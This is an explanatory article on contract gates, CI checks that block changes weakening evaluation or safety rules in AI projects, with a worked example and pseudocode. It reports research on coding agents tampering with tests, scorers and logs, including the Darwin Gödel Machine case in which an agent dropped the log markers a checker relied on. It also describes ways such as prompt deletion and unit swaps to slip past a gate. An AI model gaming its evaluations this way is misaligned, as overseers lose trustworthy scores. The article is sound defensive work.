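# Contract gates for AI development pipelines: automated checks that block changes weakening safety or evaluation rules

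## What a contract gate is

A contract gate is an automated check on changes to a software project. It compares each proposed change with a written list of what the author of the change may modify and what must still hold afterwards, and it blocks any change that violates the list. This is particularly useful to teams that build AI systems, because a project that trains a model usually also contains the code that scores the model and the limits the model has to meet. Anyone who can edit the whole project can therefore get a better score either by improving the model or by altering the scoring. The terminology is not settled, and engineers and researchers also use the terms "release gate", "acceptance gate", "containment floor" and "policy check" for mechanisms that overlap with contract gates but differ in detail.

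### How much code AI systems now write

The question became pressing when AI systems began to write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. By October, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called that number "meaningless" because AI influenced every part of the code that Google's engineers touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences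 almost all code at Google*.

These are the companies' own counts. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of edits. It also notes that Anthropic warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also sells the coding agent whose output it is counting. The figures support the claim "most of the code", but hardly anything more exact.

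For contract gates, the kind of code an AI writes matters as much as the amount. Business Standard reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. The same model family therefore works on both the product and the tools used to evaluate it. Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the real gain. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. An automated Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they merge. A contract gate instead checks whether the author of a change had permission to make it.

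### The path of one change

A small constructed project will serve as the example throughout. No real team runs it. It has four parts:

- `train.py` trains the model. The agent may edit this file.
- `eval/` is a folder with the scoring code and 1,000 test prompts.
- `limits.yaml` sets a limit on the trained model: at most 2% of its answers may be harmful, which comes to 20 answers in 1,000.
- `contract.yaml` lists what the agent may change and what must stay true.

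Here, an agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a task. A model's harness is the prompts, tools, rules and scoring code around it. In this project, the harness includes `eval/` and `limits.yaml`.

Suppose the current model gives 31 harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts, and a developer asks the agent to bring the rate under the limit. The agent starts from a copy of the base commit, the approved version of the project. It edits `train.py`, trains a model, looks at the result and edits again. When it finishes, the version-control program (usually Git) computes the diff, a list of the lines and files that the change adds, removes or renames relative to the base commit. The agent submits the diff as a pull request, a request to adopt the change. A continuous integration (CI) service then runs the project's checks automatically. If the checks pass, and a reviewer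 approves the change where the project requires review, a merge makes it part of the approved version. Every later training run uses the new code, and the next agent starts from it.

Checks can stand at several points on this path. The software architect Chris Richardson describes four of them in *GenAI-based development platform*, an account of his own set-up for coding agents:

- a written checklist that the agent is supposed to work through before it commits, that is, records, a change
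- a Git hook, a script that Git itself runs at the moment of the commit
- a set of CI jobs that run on every push or merge
- an automated review of the pull request, whose failure can prevent the merge.

Richardson added the hook partly because the agent often argued with the checklist, for instance by calling a flaw in the code "pre-existing" and not fixing it. If the agent gets round the hook, the CI jobs still run. This is one practitioner's experience and he gives no measurements, but the arrangement is not unusual. GitHub, the largest host for such projects, offers a version of it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes how GitHub extended its automatic security scans that year to changes made by other companies' coding agents. The scans look for vulnerable code, dependencies with known flaws, and leaked passwords or keys, and they can run before the pull request is final.

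### Contract, check and gate

A *contract* is a machine-readable list of what an automated system may change in a project and what must stay true after any change. The one in the example project could be as short as this:

```
may_edit:
  - train.py
no_change:
  - eval/
  - contract.yaml
may_only_lower:
  - limits.yaml: max_harmful_percent
anything_else: refuse
```

A *protected file* is one that the contract forbids the agent to change, or allows it to change only in stated ways. The agent may not change the scoring code or the test prompts at all. It may lower the 2% limit in `limits.yaml` but not raise it. `contract.yaml` is also a protected file, because an agent that could edit it could remove another file's protection and then change that file.

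A *contract check* is the program that takes the base commit, one proposed change to it and the contract, and returns a verdict on whether the change follows the contract. It doesn't have to train the model or infer what the agent was trying to do. For example, a diff that changes only `train.py` passes, but if it also changes the 2 in `limits.yaml` to a 5, it fails, and the check can report the line.

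A *contract gate* is a contract check that prevents the changes it rejects from taking effect. The same program can be only a check in one project and a gate in another, depending on how the team connects it. If it shows a red cross beside the pull request but the merge button still works, it is only a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same distinction for reviews in general: an advisory review can record a rejection and still leave the rejected action open, whereas an effective gate ties the decision to a point of enforcement. Theo Valmis, writing for O'Reilly in August 2026, accepts that either warning or blocking can work, but wants the team to choose deliberately rather than leave the choice to each developer or pull request.

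The closest published relative of such a gate comes from mathematics. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, had a language model repair broken proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For each task a contract names the one region of text that the model may edit, the theorem that must still be there afterwards, and a few commands that the model may not use, such as the one that admits a theorem without proof. Write R for the original project, R′ for the changed one and C for the contract. The rule for accepting a repair is then

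Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C).

Build(R′) holds when Isabelle accepts the changed project, R′. Conforms(R, R′, C) holds when the contract, C, permits the changes between the old version, R, and the new one. Build depends only on the new version, but Conforms depends on both because the new version doesn't show what used to be there. The team's checker decides conformance separately from Isabelle and never infers it from a successful build.

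A contract that lists only the files to protect leaves every other file open to change. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates the problem using local copies of files from a public repository. In that code, the policy module that decides how many people must approve a high-risk change depends on a second file. Editing one line of the second file lowered the number of required approvals from 1 to 0. A check that covered only the policy module accepted the edit because the module had not changed, while a check that covered both files rejected it. In the example project, a contract that protected `eval/` but not `limits.yaml` would have the same weakness.

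Some real projects come close to the example. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own harness. The scoring code and private test data stay outside the agent's container, so the agent cannot read its hidden grade or change how it is graded. *SecProbe* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that produces security exercises for coding agents and repairs the faulty ones. Its rules forbid repairs that weaken the tests or alter the grading harness to get a pass. An AI reviewer gives an opinion on each exercise, but a deterministic program, which always returns the same verdict for the same input, makes the final decision on whether to admit it.

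### Instructions, tests, thresholds and filters

People confuse contract gates with several more familiar devices, most often with instructions. A developer can write "do not edit `eval/`" in the agent's prompt, or in a rules file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent may well comply, but nothing stops it if it doesn't. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a system in which agents reconstruct existing applications from specifications. During development, a weaker model read a written rule, showed that it had understood the rule, and broke it anyway. The developers then installed a hook that blocks edits to the specification folder, whether or not the model understands the rule. Rules files are still a serious alternative to gates, because they take almost no effort to set up and can prevent a bad change before the agent writes it.

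An ordinary test checks whether the code works. In the example project, a test might run `train.py` on a small sample and confirm that it produces a model file. If the agent rewrites the scoring code so that it counts fewer answers as harmful, the program still runs, the file still appears and the test passes. Woodcock and colleagues measured how often something similar happened in their own setting. Isabelle accepted the final candidate in 144 of 180 runs, and in six of those 144 the model had altered text that the contract protected. In one case it had added the conclusion it was supposed to prove as an assumption, which made the proof trivial. Isabelle checked that theorem correctly, but it was no longer the one the developer had asked about. The rate of about 4% comes from a single model on twelve tasks drawn from the researchers' own projects, so it is weak evidence about other settings.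 The results do show that a build can pass with an unauthorised change in it, without anyone staging the failure.

Valmis gives an everyday example, which is a composite of cases. An agent writes a clean new feature that stores customer records directly in the database. The tests pass and a reviewer approves the change. But the team had banned direct database access two years earlier, because the audit log depends on a service that the new code bypasses. Nobody now on the team remembers the ban, and no test covered it. A contract could have enforced it if someone had written it as a rule that a program can apply to a diff.

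An evaluation threshold is a limit that the trained model's results must meet, such as the 2% in `limits.yaml`. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives a sample deployment policy with a similar threshold, under which the system is deployed only if its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its safety training) is above 0.95 and it meets requirements on its data and document search. A threshold check doesn't test whether the measurement is sound. With 31 harmful answers in 1,000, the example model fails at 3.1%. If the agent deletes twelve of the prompts that drew harmful answers, 19 remain out of 988, the rate falls to 1.92%, and the model passes without having improved. The contract gate would have blocked the change earlier, at the deleted lines in `eval/`, without using the model's score. A project needs both checks because a contract gate would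 pass an edit to `train.py` that makes the model worse.

Runtime filters act later still, once the example model is in service. A filter might check each answer before the user sees it and withhold the harmful ones. It runs once per answer, while the contract gate runs once per change and checks only files. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) uses "contract" differently, to mean limits on what an agent may do while it works. In the paper's example of a bug fix, the agent may read files and run tests freely, but needs a person's approval to delete a file, push code to the shared repository or fetch something from the network. Because those limits govern actions, they would permit an edit to `limits.yaml` if the agent was allowed to write in that folder.

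One system can have both kinds of control, and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) carefully distinguishes them. In Soni's agent runtime, every action needs a one-time token, which a control component issues only after allowing that action. Separately, a "release gate" runs in CI on every change to the runtime's code, using pass-or-fail tests that the developer writes before the feature they test. The runtime can also propose changes to its own policy rules. Stricter rules take effect automatically, but a human must merge looser ones. Soni's release gate is broader than a contract gate because it mostly tests behaviour, but his treatment of policy changes is a contract in the sense used here. All of the evidence comes from Soni's tests of his own system.

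Some systems are borderline cases. Dispach, the tool in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), turns a chat model into an agent whose tools, schedules and permissions are all set in one configuration file, and the agent can edit parts of that file during a conversation. A "floor" in the editing tool rejects changes to six protected settings, even when the owner asks for them in the chat. It also rejects changes to any setting that the developers have not expressly listed as changeable, which is the same default as the last line of the example contract. The floor involves no diff, CI or merge, but it does a contract gate's job because it checks proposed changes to the rules and blocks forbidden ones when the agent tries to write them.

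### Older uses of the word

"Contract" came into programming chiefly through Bertrand Meyer, who developed *design by contract* in the 1980s together with his programming language Eiffel. Each routine has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine then guarantees. An invariant is a statement that holds before and after every call. A contract gate applies this idea to the program's text rather than to the running program. The base commit satisfies certain statements, and the version after the merge must satisfy them too. Woodcock and colleagues call their central rule a frame condition, a term from the same tradition. In program specification, a frame condition lists what an operation must leave alone, and they apply the term to edits.

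Interface contract tests came later, with software made of many separate services. Two teams record the format of the requests and replies that their services exchange, and a test fails when either service departs from that record. *Rebuild Dossier* copies such contracts word for word from the old application and checks them before running any behaviour tests. These contracts protect an agreement between two programs, but an agent that could edit the record could still change the agreement.

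Contract gates are closest in form to policy as code, an older practice in which teams that run servers and networks write their security rules and deployment limits as files that a program can evaluate. A configuration that opens a database to the public internet, for example, fails automatically before it goes live. A contract gate on an AI project has the same parts but operates under harder conditions, because the agent whose changes it checks often has a score to raise, and the files that determine the score are in the same project.

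## When a change weakens a rule

The example contract lets the agent lower the 2% limit but not raise it. When a rule is a single number, it is easy to see which direction loosens it. This is harder to see with changes to test prompts or scoring code, so a definition that covers all these cases has to start from what a rule accepts.

### Comparing two versions of a rule

Let A(R) be the set of project versions that a rule R accepts. "Rule" here means everything that affects the verdict, which for the example limit is the number in `limits.yaml` together with the prompts and scoring code in `eval/`. Suppose a change replaces R with R′. To compare the two, apply both to the same versions of the rest of the project. There are four possible outcomes:

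- R′ is *weaker* than R if A(R) is a proper subset of A(R′), so that R′ accepts everything R accepted and at least one version more.
- R′ is *tighter* than R if A(R′) is a proper subset of A(R).
- R′ is *equivalent* to R if the two sets are the same.
- R′ and R are *incomparable* if neither set contains the other.

A *weakening* is a change that makes a rule weaker, and a *tightening* is a change that makes it tighter.

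Raising the limit from 2% to 3% weakens the rule. A model could previously pass with up to 20 harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts, and can now pass with up to 30. The current model gave 31, so it fails under both limits and the agent gains nothing from the edit today. But a later model with 25 harmful answers would now pass.

Now suppose that the agent lowers the limit from 2% to 1% and also replaces the 1,000 prompts with different ones. The change to `limits.yaml` looks like a tightening, but if the new prompts are milder, the current model might give only 8 harmful answers. It would then pass the new rule at 0.8%, although it fails the old one at 3.1%. Another model that gives 15 harmful answers on either set would pass the old rule and fail the new one. The two rules are therefore incomparable. The `may_only_lower` line in the contract would allow the new limit, so only the ban on changes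 to `eval/` would stop the agent.

Under this definition, if a project must pass every test in a suite, adding a test can never weaken the suite and deleting one can never tighten it, because the suite accepts only the versions that all of its tests accept. Deleting a redundant test doesn't change which versions the suite accepts, but it does remove an overlapping safeguard, and that loss matters for gates that allow or block changes based on test results.

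A single version that R refused and R′ accepts is enough to show that a rule has become looser somewhere. Showing that no such version exists is harder, because the claim covers every possible version. A program can check this for two limits on the same measurement by comparing the numbers, but no program can check it for every pair of pieces of scoring code. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites the same theorem to support the broader claim that a perfect automatic verifier of code is not a realistic goal.

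### The same text with a weaker effect

A rule can become weaker even if nobody edits the line that states it. Suppose the team adds a stricter limit for one especially dangerous topic, allowing no harmful answers to a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The agent keeps the limit at zero but deletes 800 of the prompts. This is a weakening by the definition above, because every version that passed before still passes, and so does any version whose only harmful answers were to the deleted prompts.

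Its size follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers, and treat the n prompts as independent random draws from the questions that users might ask. The probability of seeing no harmful answer is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 1,000 prompts and no harmful answers, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. With 200 prompts, the bound is 1.5%, five times as high, but the report still shows zero harmful answers and a pass.

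Cutting the prompts from 1,000 to 200 has a less clear-cut effect on the original 2% limit, which allows 20 harmful answers in 1,000 but only 4 in 200. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 3% passes about 3% of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 28% of the time with 200. But a model with a true rate of 1% passes slightly less often on the short test, about 95% of the time instead of more than 99%. Because the short test passes more bad models but also rejects a few more good ones, neither rule is strictly weaker than the other. A team that blocks only changes proven to weaken a rule would allow this one, although it makes the limit much less useful.

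These figures assume that the agent deletes prompts at random. An agent that chooses which prompts to delete can have a much larger effect with fewer deletions, and twelve were enough in the earlier example.

### Which parts of an evaluation can change

An evaluation has at least six parts that a change can weaken:

| Part | What the change does | In the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | Alters the reference that the scorer compares results with | A label in `eval/` goes from "harmful" to "acceptable" |
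| Scoring code | Alters how an answer becomes a score | The scorer counts fewer kinds of answer as harmful |
| Scope | Reduces the cases that the rule covers | The test uses 200 prompts instead of 1,000 |
| Threshold | Moves the limit | The limit goes from 2% to 3% |
| Exceptions | Adds cases that the rule lets through | A list exempts one topic from the count |
| Logs | Removes records that a later check needs | The scoring run stops saving the model's answers |

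Published taxonomies classify these changes differently. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, studied how coding agents get past tests during training. It uses "test-oracle tampering" for changes to whatever decides correctness, including expected outputs, assertions and markers that skip a test. Its "evaluation-harness tampering" covers changes to the surrounding setup, such as configuration, time limits, retries and test selection. Skipping a test and leaving it unselected have the same effect on scope, but they belong to different categories because the edits are in different places. This division is practical for contract writers because a contract has to name files.

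In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) study agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness and keep the versions that score best. They classify each bad edit by the job of the edited code (running a version, evaluating it, selecting among versions, recording results, or passing material on to the next round) and by the obligation the edit breaks. The seven obligations include that a measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it, that a record must match the event it describes, and that every required item must be present, which deleting test prompts violates. Overwriting a measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it is a recording failure, and it makes any later rule that reads the saved score accept everything.

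Neither label depends on the agent's intent or on whether the edit helped the agent, and neither does the definition by accepted sets. But tampering is a wider category than weakening. For example, an agent that reads test data it isn't allowed to see breaks an access obligation, and may score higher, without weakening any rule.

Estimates of how often agents tamper with tests and evaluators vary widely. The Qwen Team's automated review of training runs found test-oracle tampering in 3.69% of them and evaluation-harness tampering in 8.25%. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran two agents on three machine-learning tasks and recorded attempts to tamper with the evaluator in half of the runs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit the published runs of five systems and found tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations, depending on the system.

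Much of the spread in these percentages probably comes from what each team counted, and none of the percentages measures how often a change weakened a rule. Atinafu and Cohen counted any proposed or applied edit to the main evaluation file, so a harmless tidy-up would count. In one of the Qwen Team's examples of test-oracle tampering, an agent quoted an instruction not to modify the tests, then put a new file for reproducing a bug in the test folder. The team acknowledges that the file may have been an honest attempt to reproduce the bug, and says reviewers have to separate harness edits from legitimate changes for compatibility.

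It is also unclear how much the edits helped. In the Qwen Team's data, 47% of runs with test-oracle tampering and 41% of those with harness tampering passed, compared with 60% of all runs. The team had already closed several known shortcuts in the environment, which may be why the edits didn't help. The lower pass rates may also reflect agents editing tests mainly when a problem is too hard for them. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, however, reported scores were substantially above the true ones when the agent could change the evaluation, and close to them when the evaluation was locked.

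### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing log

The best-known example of weakening a rule through logs comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system in which a coding agent modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and archives the versions that can still edit code. It picks the parents of later versions from this archive, favoring those with high scores.

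In one experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when no test had run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever it actually used a tool. A separate checker then searched the model's text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

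Each version of the agent worked on three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for showing no sign of a fabricated tool call. If it showed none, it could earn up to one more point for actually using tools throughout, so a perfect average was 2.0. The researchers hid the checker from the agent while it modified itself and told the agent not to change the markers.

Over 150 iterations, the system produced one version that scored 1.67 and reduced the fabrication. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped writing the markers to the log and recorded tool calls in a different format. The checker no longer found markers in the model's text, so it reported no fabrication, but the model still had the fault. A comment in the changed code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", so a reviewer could easily take the change for a routine clean-up.

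The rule "no fabricated tool calls" now accepted versions that fabricated them, even though the agent hadn't changed the checker or the scoring formula and couldn't see either. The researchers saw more of this behaviour when the agent could read the checker, so hiding it did help somewhat. But the checker depended on a log that the agent produced itself, so a contract would have had to protect the lines that wrote the markers as well as the checker's file.

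This is one incident on three tasks with an old model, and the researchers found it by inspecting the result. Some evidence suggests that changes to records were common in the system. When Wang and colleagues audited its published runs, 30% of the tampering they found concerned recording. Each version inherits its parent's code, so some of the tampering lasted, and the final best agents carried an average of 3.5 findings from their ancestors. Those numbers come from GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that caught 74.9% of the tampering planted in a test set and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits planted beside it. The real changes have no verified labels, and the model is more likely to raise a false alarm on a change that contains many harmless edits.

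### Tests that use stand-ins

Ordinary test-writing can also leave a rule weaker than it looks. A test may replace a real component, such as a database or a web service, with a stand-in called a *mock* so that the test runs quickly and gives the same result each time. The test then shows only that the code works with the mock, so the code can pass the test and still fail in use if the real component behaves differently.

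In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They identified 48,563 commits by coding agents from author and co-author names. Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits introduced mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

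The difference might partly reflect the kinds of projects that use agents. In projects where agents were more active, the gap was somewhat smaller, at 36% to 28%. The method identifies mocks by words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" in the names used in test code, and it was right for 94 of 100 commits checked by hand. Agent-written code that a developer committed without crediting the agent would count as human work, which could skew the comparison in either direction.

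Whether a mock weakens a test suite depends on what it replaces. If a commit replaces the real database in an existing test with a mock, code that works only with the mock will now pass. But a new test with a mock can't weaken the suite, because adding a test never does. Hora and Robbes counted commits that introduced mocks without separating these two cases. Their study shows that agents rely on mocks more than other authors do, which may produce tests that are less informative about real behaviour, but it doesn't show how often agents weaken existing tests.

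### When the test is wrong

Corrections are the hardest changes to judge. Suppose the scorer in the example project marks as harmful every answer that names a certain poison, even if the answer refuses to help. Of the current model's 31 "harmful" answers, 12 are such refusals. If the agent corrects the scorer, the count falls to 19 and the rate to 1.9%, so the model passes.

This change is a weakening by the definition, because the new scorer accepts every version the old one did, plus some it refused. The resulting rate is also almost the same as the 1.92% the agent got by deleting twelve prompts. An edit that made the scorer ignore twelve truly harmful answers could look the same as the correction, so someone has to read the twelve answers to tell them apart.

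A correction to an overly strict test adds only versions the team wants the rule to accept, while a harmful weakening adds versions it doesn't want accepted. A contract check can use the old and new versions of the rule, but the team usually hasn't written down in full what it wants the rule to accept. The Qwen Team similarly notes that tests in general only approximate what people want, and that people often can't say exactly what they want until they see a result they dislike.

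Some corrections don't count as weakenings. If a test expects 41 where the right answer is 42, the corrected test rejects versions that the old one accepted and accepts versions that the old one rejected. The two tests are therefore incomparable, as they would also be if someone had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Evidence from coding benchmarks suggests that wrong tests are too common for a team to forbid all edits to tests and live with the occasional exception. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, each with tests that the model doesn't see. Three experts reviewed every problem before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious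 faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4% of the 138 problems. According to the company's summary, at least that share had tests that reject correct solutions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

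OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem was sound, the 82 faulty ones would be about 16% of the 500. In the audit, OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its endorsement, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Outsiders adapted these benchmark tests from a project's history, and a team's own tests may match its code better. Still, several rounds of expert review had not removed the faults.

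A ban on test edits therefore causes a problem when a test is wrong. The agent can leave the test failing, which blocks a good change, or make the program match the faulty test. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a test's expected output contains a spelling mistake, so the agent can pass only by copying the mistake into the program.

Tests can also accept wrong solutions. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 solutions by coding agents that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. An AI system wrote additional tests from each task's description and kept only those that the benchmark's reference solution passed. A second AI reviewer then rejected tests that asked for more than the description did. The remaining tests showed that 34.4% of the solutions violated a requirement of their task. Repairing a test suite can therefore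 mean loosening one test and adding another in the same change. The new suite then usually accepts some solutions that the old one rejected and rejects some that it accepted.

A developer who proposes a correction can at least supply example versions as evidence. One should be a version that everyone agrees is right but the old test rejects, which shows that the test was too strict. Others should have known faults and still be rejected by the new test. The Qwen Team applies a similar check when it builds training tasks, requiring each test to fail on the code with the bug and pass on the code with the fix. The team warns that this doesn't guarantee that the test matches the task. The misspelled message would get through if the reference fix contained the same mistake.

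Language models can help with the judgement, but they miss some harmful edits and flag some harmless ones. Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real changes, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. When they pointed models to a particular edit, Claude Opus 5 did best, classifying 90.4% correctly. When the models had to find the harmful edits themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, but wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. A team that merges dozens of test corrections a week can expect several wrong verdicts.

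Some systems let an agent tighten rules on its own but not loosen them, which avoids part of the problem. The example contract is stricter and blocks every edit to `eval/`. If the agent finds the fault in the scorer, it can report the twelve refusals, but a person has to correct the scorer in a separate change. Until then, a model that meets the 2% limit stays blocked.

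## How a contract check decides, step by step

The short contract shown earlier blocks every change to `eval/`, including useful ones. A team that often adds test prompts would want finer rules, so the version below has separate rules for the prompts, the scoring code and the limits. It assumes that `eval/` holds two files, `score.py` and `prompts.jsonl`, and that `limits.yaml` has a second field, a currently empty list of topics exempt from the harm count.

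### The contract and the check

```
free:
  - train.py
protected:
  - {id: harm-limit,   file: limits.yaml, field: max_harmful_percent, kind: number}
  - {id: exemptions,   file: limits.yaml, field: exempt_topics, kind: list}
  - {id: other-limits, file: limits.yaml, field: everything_else, kind: hash}
  - {id: test-prompts, file: eval/prompts.jsonl, kind: tests}
  - {id: scoring-code, file: eval/score.py, kind: hash}
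  - {id: contract,     file: contract.yaml, kind: hash}
unlisted: refuse
```

Each line under `protected` names a rule, the place where the check finds the value, and the kind of comparison it makes. The `other-limits` rule covers the rest of `limits.yaml`. Without it, an agent could add a setting, such as a switch that turns the limit off, beside the two known fields.

The check itself fits in 26 lines of pseudocode:

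```
 1  check(base, proposed):
 2    contract = read contract.yaml from base
 3    results = []
 4    for each path whose content differs between base and proposed:
 5      rules = the protected rules for path
 6      if there are any rules:
 7        if path is missing from proposed:
 8          add REFUSE, "protected file deleted or renamed"
 9        else:
10          for each rule: add compare(rule, base, proposed)
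11      else if path is free:
12        add ALLOW, "free file"
13      else:
14        add REFUSE, "unlisted file"
15    return the strictest result, with every rule and reason
16
17  compare(rule, base, proposed):
18    old = the rule's value in base
19    new = the rule's value in proposed
20    if new is missing or unreadable:               return REFUSE
21    if kind is number and new > old:               return REFUSE
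22    if kind is list and new has an extra item:     return REFUSE
23    if kind is hash and new differs from old:      return REFUSE
24    if kind is tests and new lacks an old item:    return REFUSE
25    if kind is tests and new has an extra item:    return PERSON
26    return ALLOW
```

Line 2 reads the contract from the base commit because an agent could otherwise edit the contract and have the check apply the edited version.

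Line 4 lists every path that differs, including new, deleted and renamed files. Git infers renames by comparing file contents rather than storing them, so a file that an agent renames and heavily rewrites may appear as a deletion and an unrelated new file. The pseudocode avoids this problem by always treating a rename as the deletion of the old path and the addition of a new one.

Lines 5 to 14 classify each path as protected, free or unlisted. The check applies the protected rules first, so a broad entry under `free`, such as one covering every file ending in `.py`, can't override the protection of `score.py`.

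The comparison then depends on the kind of value. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it, so comparing hashes shows whether the file was edited. The only number in this contract is a maximum, so the check rejects any increase. If it were a minimum score, the check would reject any decrease. A list of exemptions may shrink but not grow. For tests, the check has to count repeated prompts, because if it compared only distinct ones, an agent could add hundreds of copies of an easy prompt without being detected.

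Line 20 covers values the check can't interpret, for example when the agent deletes the field or replaces the number 2 with the word "low". The check rejects these changes because it can't determine whether the new rule is weaker.

Line 15 combines the results. A refusal overrides a referral to a person, and a referral overrides an approval, because a merge adopts the whole change.

### Four changes

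The table shows what the check returns for four changes, each submitted separately.

| Change | Verdict | Line | Rule and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in `train.py` goes from 0.001 to 0.0005 | ALLOW | 12 | Free file |
| Limit in `limits.yaml` goes from 2% to 3% | REFUSE | 21 | `harm-limit`: value rose from 2 to 3 |
| `eval/score.py` becomes `eval/scorer.py`, with edits | REFUSE | 8 and 14 | `scoring-code`: protected file deleted or renamed; `eval/scorer.py`: unlisted file |
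| 50 prompts join the 1,000 in `eval/prompts.jsonl` | PERSON | 25 | `test-prompts`: 50 items added, none removed |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The contract lets the agent change anything in `train.py`, so the check doesn't evaluate whether 0.0005 is a better value than 0.001. For the second change, the check only compares the two numbers.

The renamed scoring file produces two refusals, either of which would block the change. A check that looked only at the new path would find no rule for `eval/scorer.py`. If the contract allowed unlisted files, the edited scorer would then pass. This contract refuses them, so the check would still block the change, but its message would describe an unlisted file, and a developer might not notice that it was the scoring code.

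Adding 50 prompts can make the test easier to pass, even though the model has more questions to answer safely. The harm limit is a percentage, and easy prompts lower the model's rate of harmful answers. A model that gives 21 harmful answers to the original 1,000 prompts fails at 2.1%. If it answers all 50 new prompts safely, its rate falls to 2.0% and it passes. With 550 added harmless prompts, even the current model would pass, with 31 harmful answers out of 1,550. The check can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, so it sends the change to a person.

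The team could avoid most of these referrals by storing new prompts as a separate set with its own limit. Every model would still have to meet the 2% limit on the original 1,000 prompts, so the addition could only tighten the evaluation. But the team would have more limits to maintain, and small sets give noisy results.

If the agent submits the new learning rate and the 3% limit together, the check refuses both. The agent can then resubmit `train.py` alone, so the check should return every reason for the refusal, not just the first.

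The verdict also depends on the base commit staying current. Suppose two agents start from the 2% limit, one lowers it to 1%, the other lowers it to 1.5%, and both changes pass. Once the first merges, the second would raise the limit from 1% to 1.5%, so the gate must rerun the check against the new base before allowing the second merge.

### What each kind of rule costs to maintain

Freezing a file is the easiest rule to write, since it takes one line and the check only compares two hashes. But a person then has to handle every legitimate edit. Even a program that tidies the spacing in `score.py` changes its hash, just as a new scoring formula would. Someone also has to protect whatever the frozen file depends on, such as a helper function that `score.py` imports from `train.py`.

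Allowing a value to move only in the stricter direction creates less work, because routine tightenings pass automatically. The team has to record the right direction for each value and keep its units the same. Suppose a developer changes the scoring code to read limits as fractions, and an agent then replaces the 2 in `limits.yaml` with 0.03. The check allows the edit because the number is lower, even though the limit has risen from 2% to 3%. Accidental tightenings also pass. If an agent lowers the limit to 0.2% by mistake, the check compares later changes with 0.2%, and only a person can raise the limit again.

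A third kind of rule forbids a count from falling, such as the number of tests or the number of events that a run logs. This rule is easy to set up, even when the check can't read the items being counted. But an agent can get round it by replacing twelve hard prompts with twelve easy ones, so the example contract compares the prompts themselves. A legitimate clean-up can also break the rule, for example when a developer merges two overlapping tests into one.

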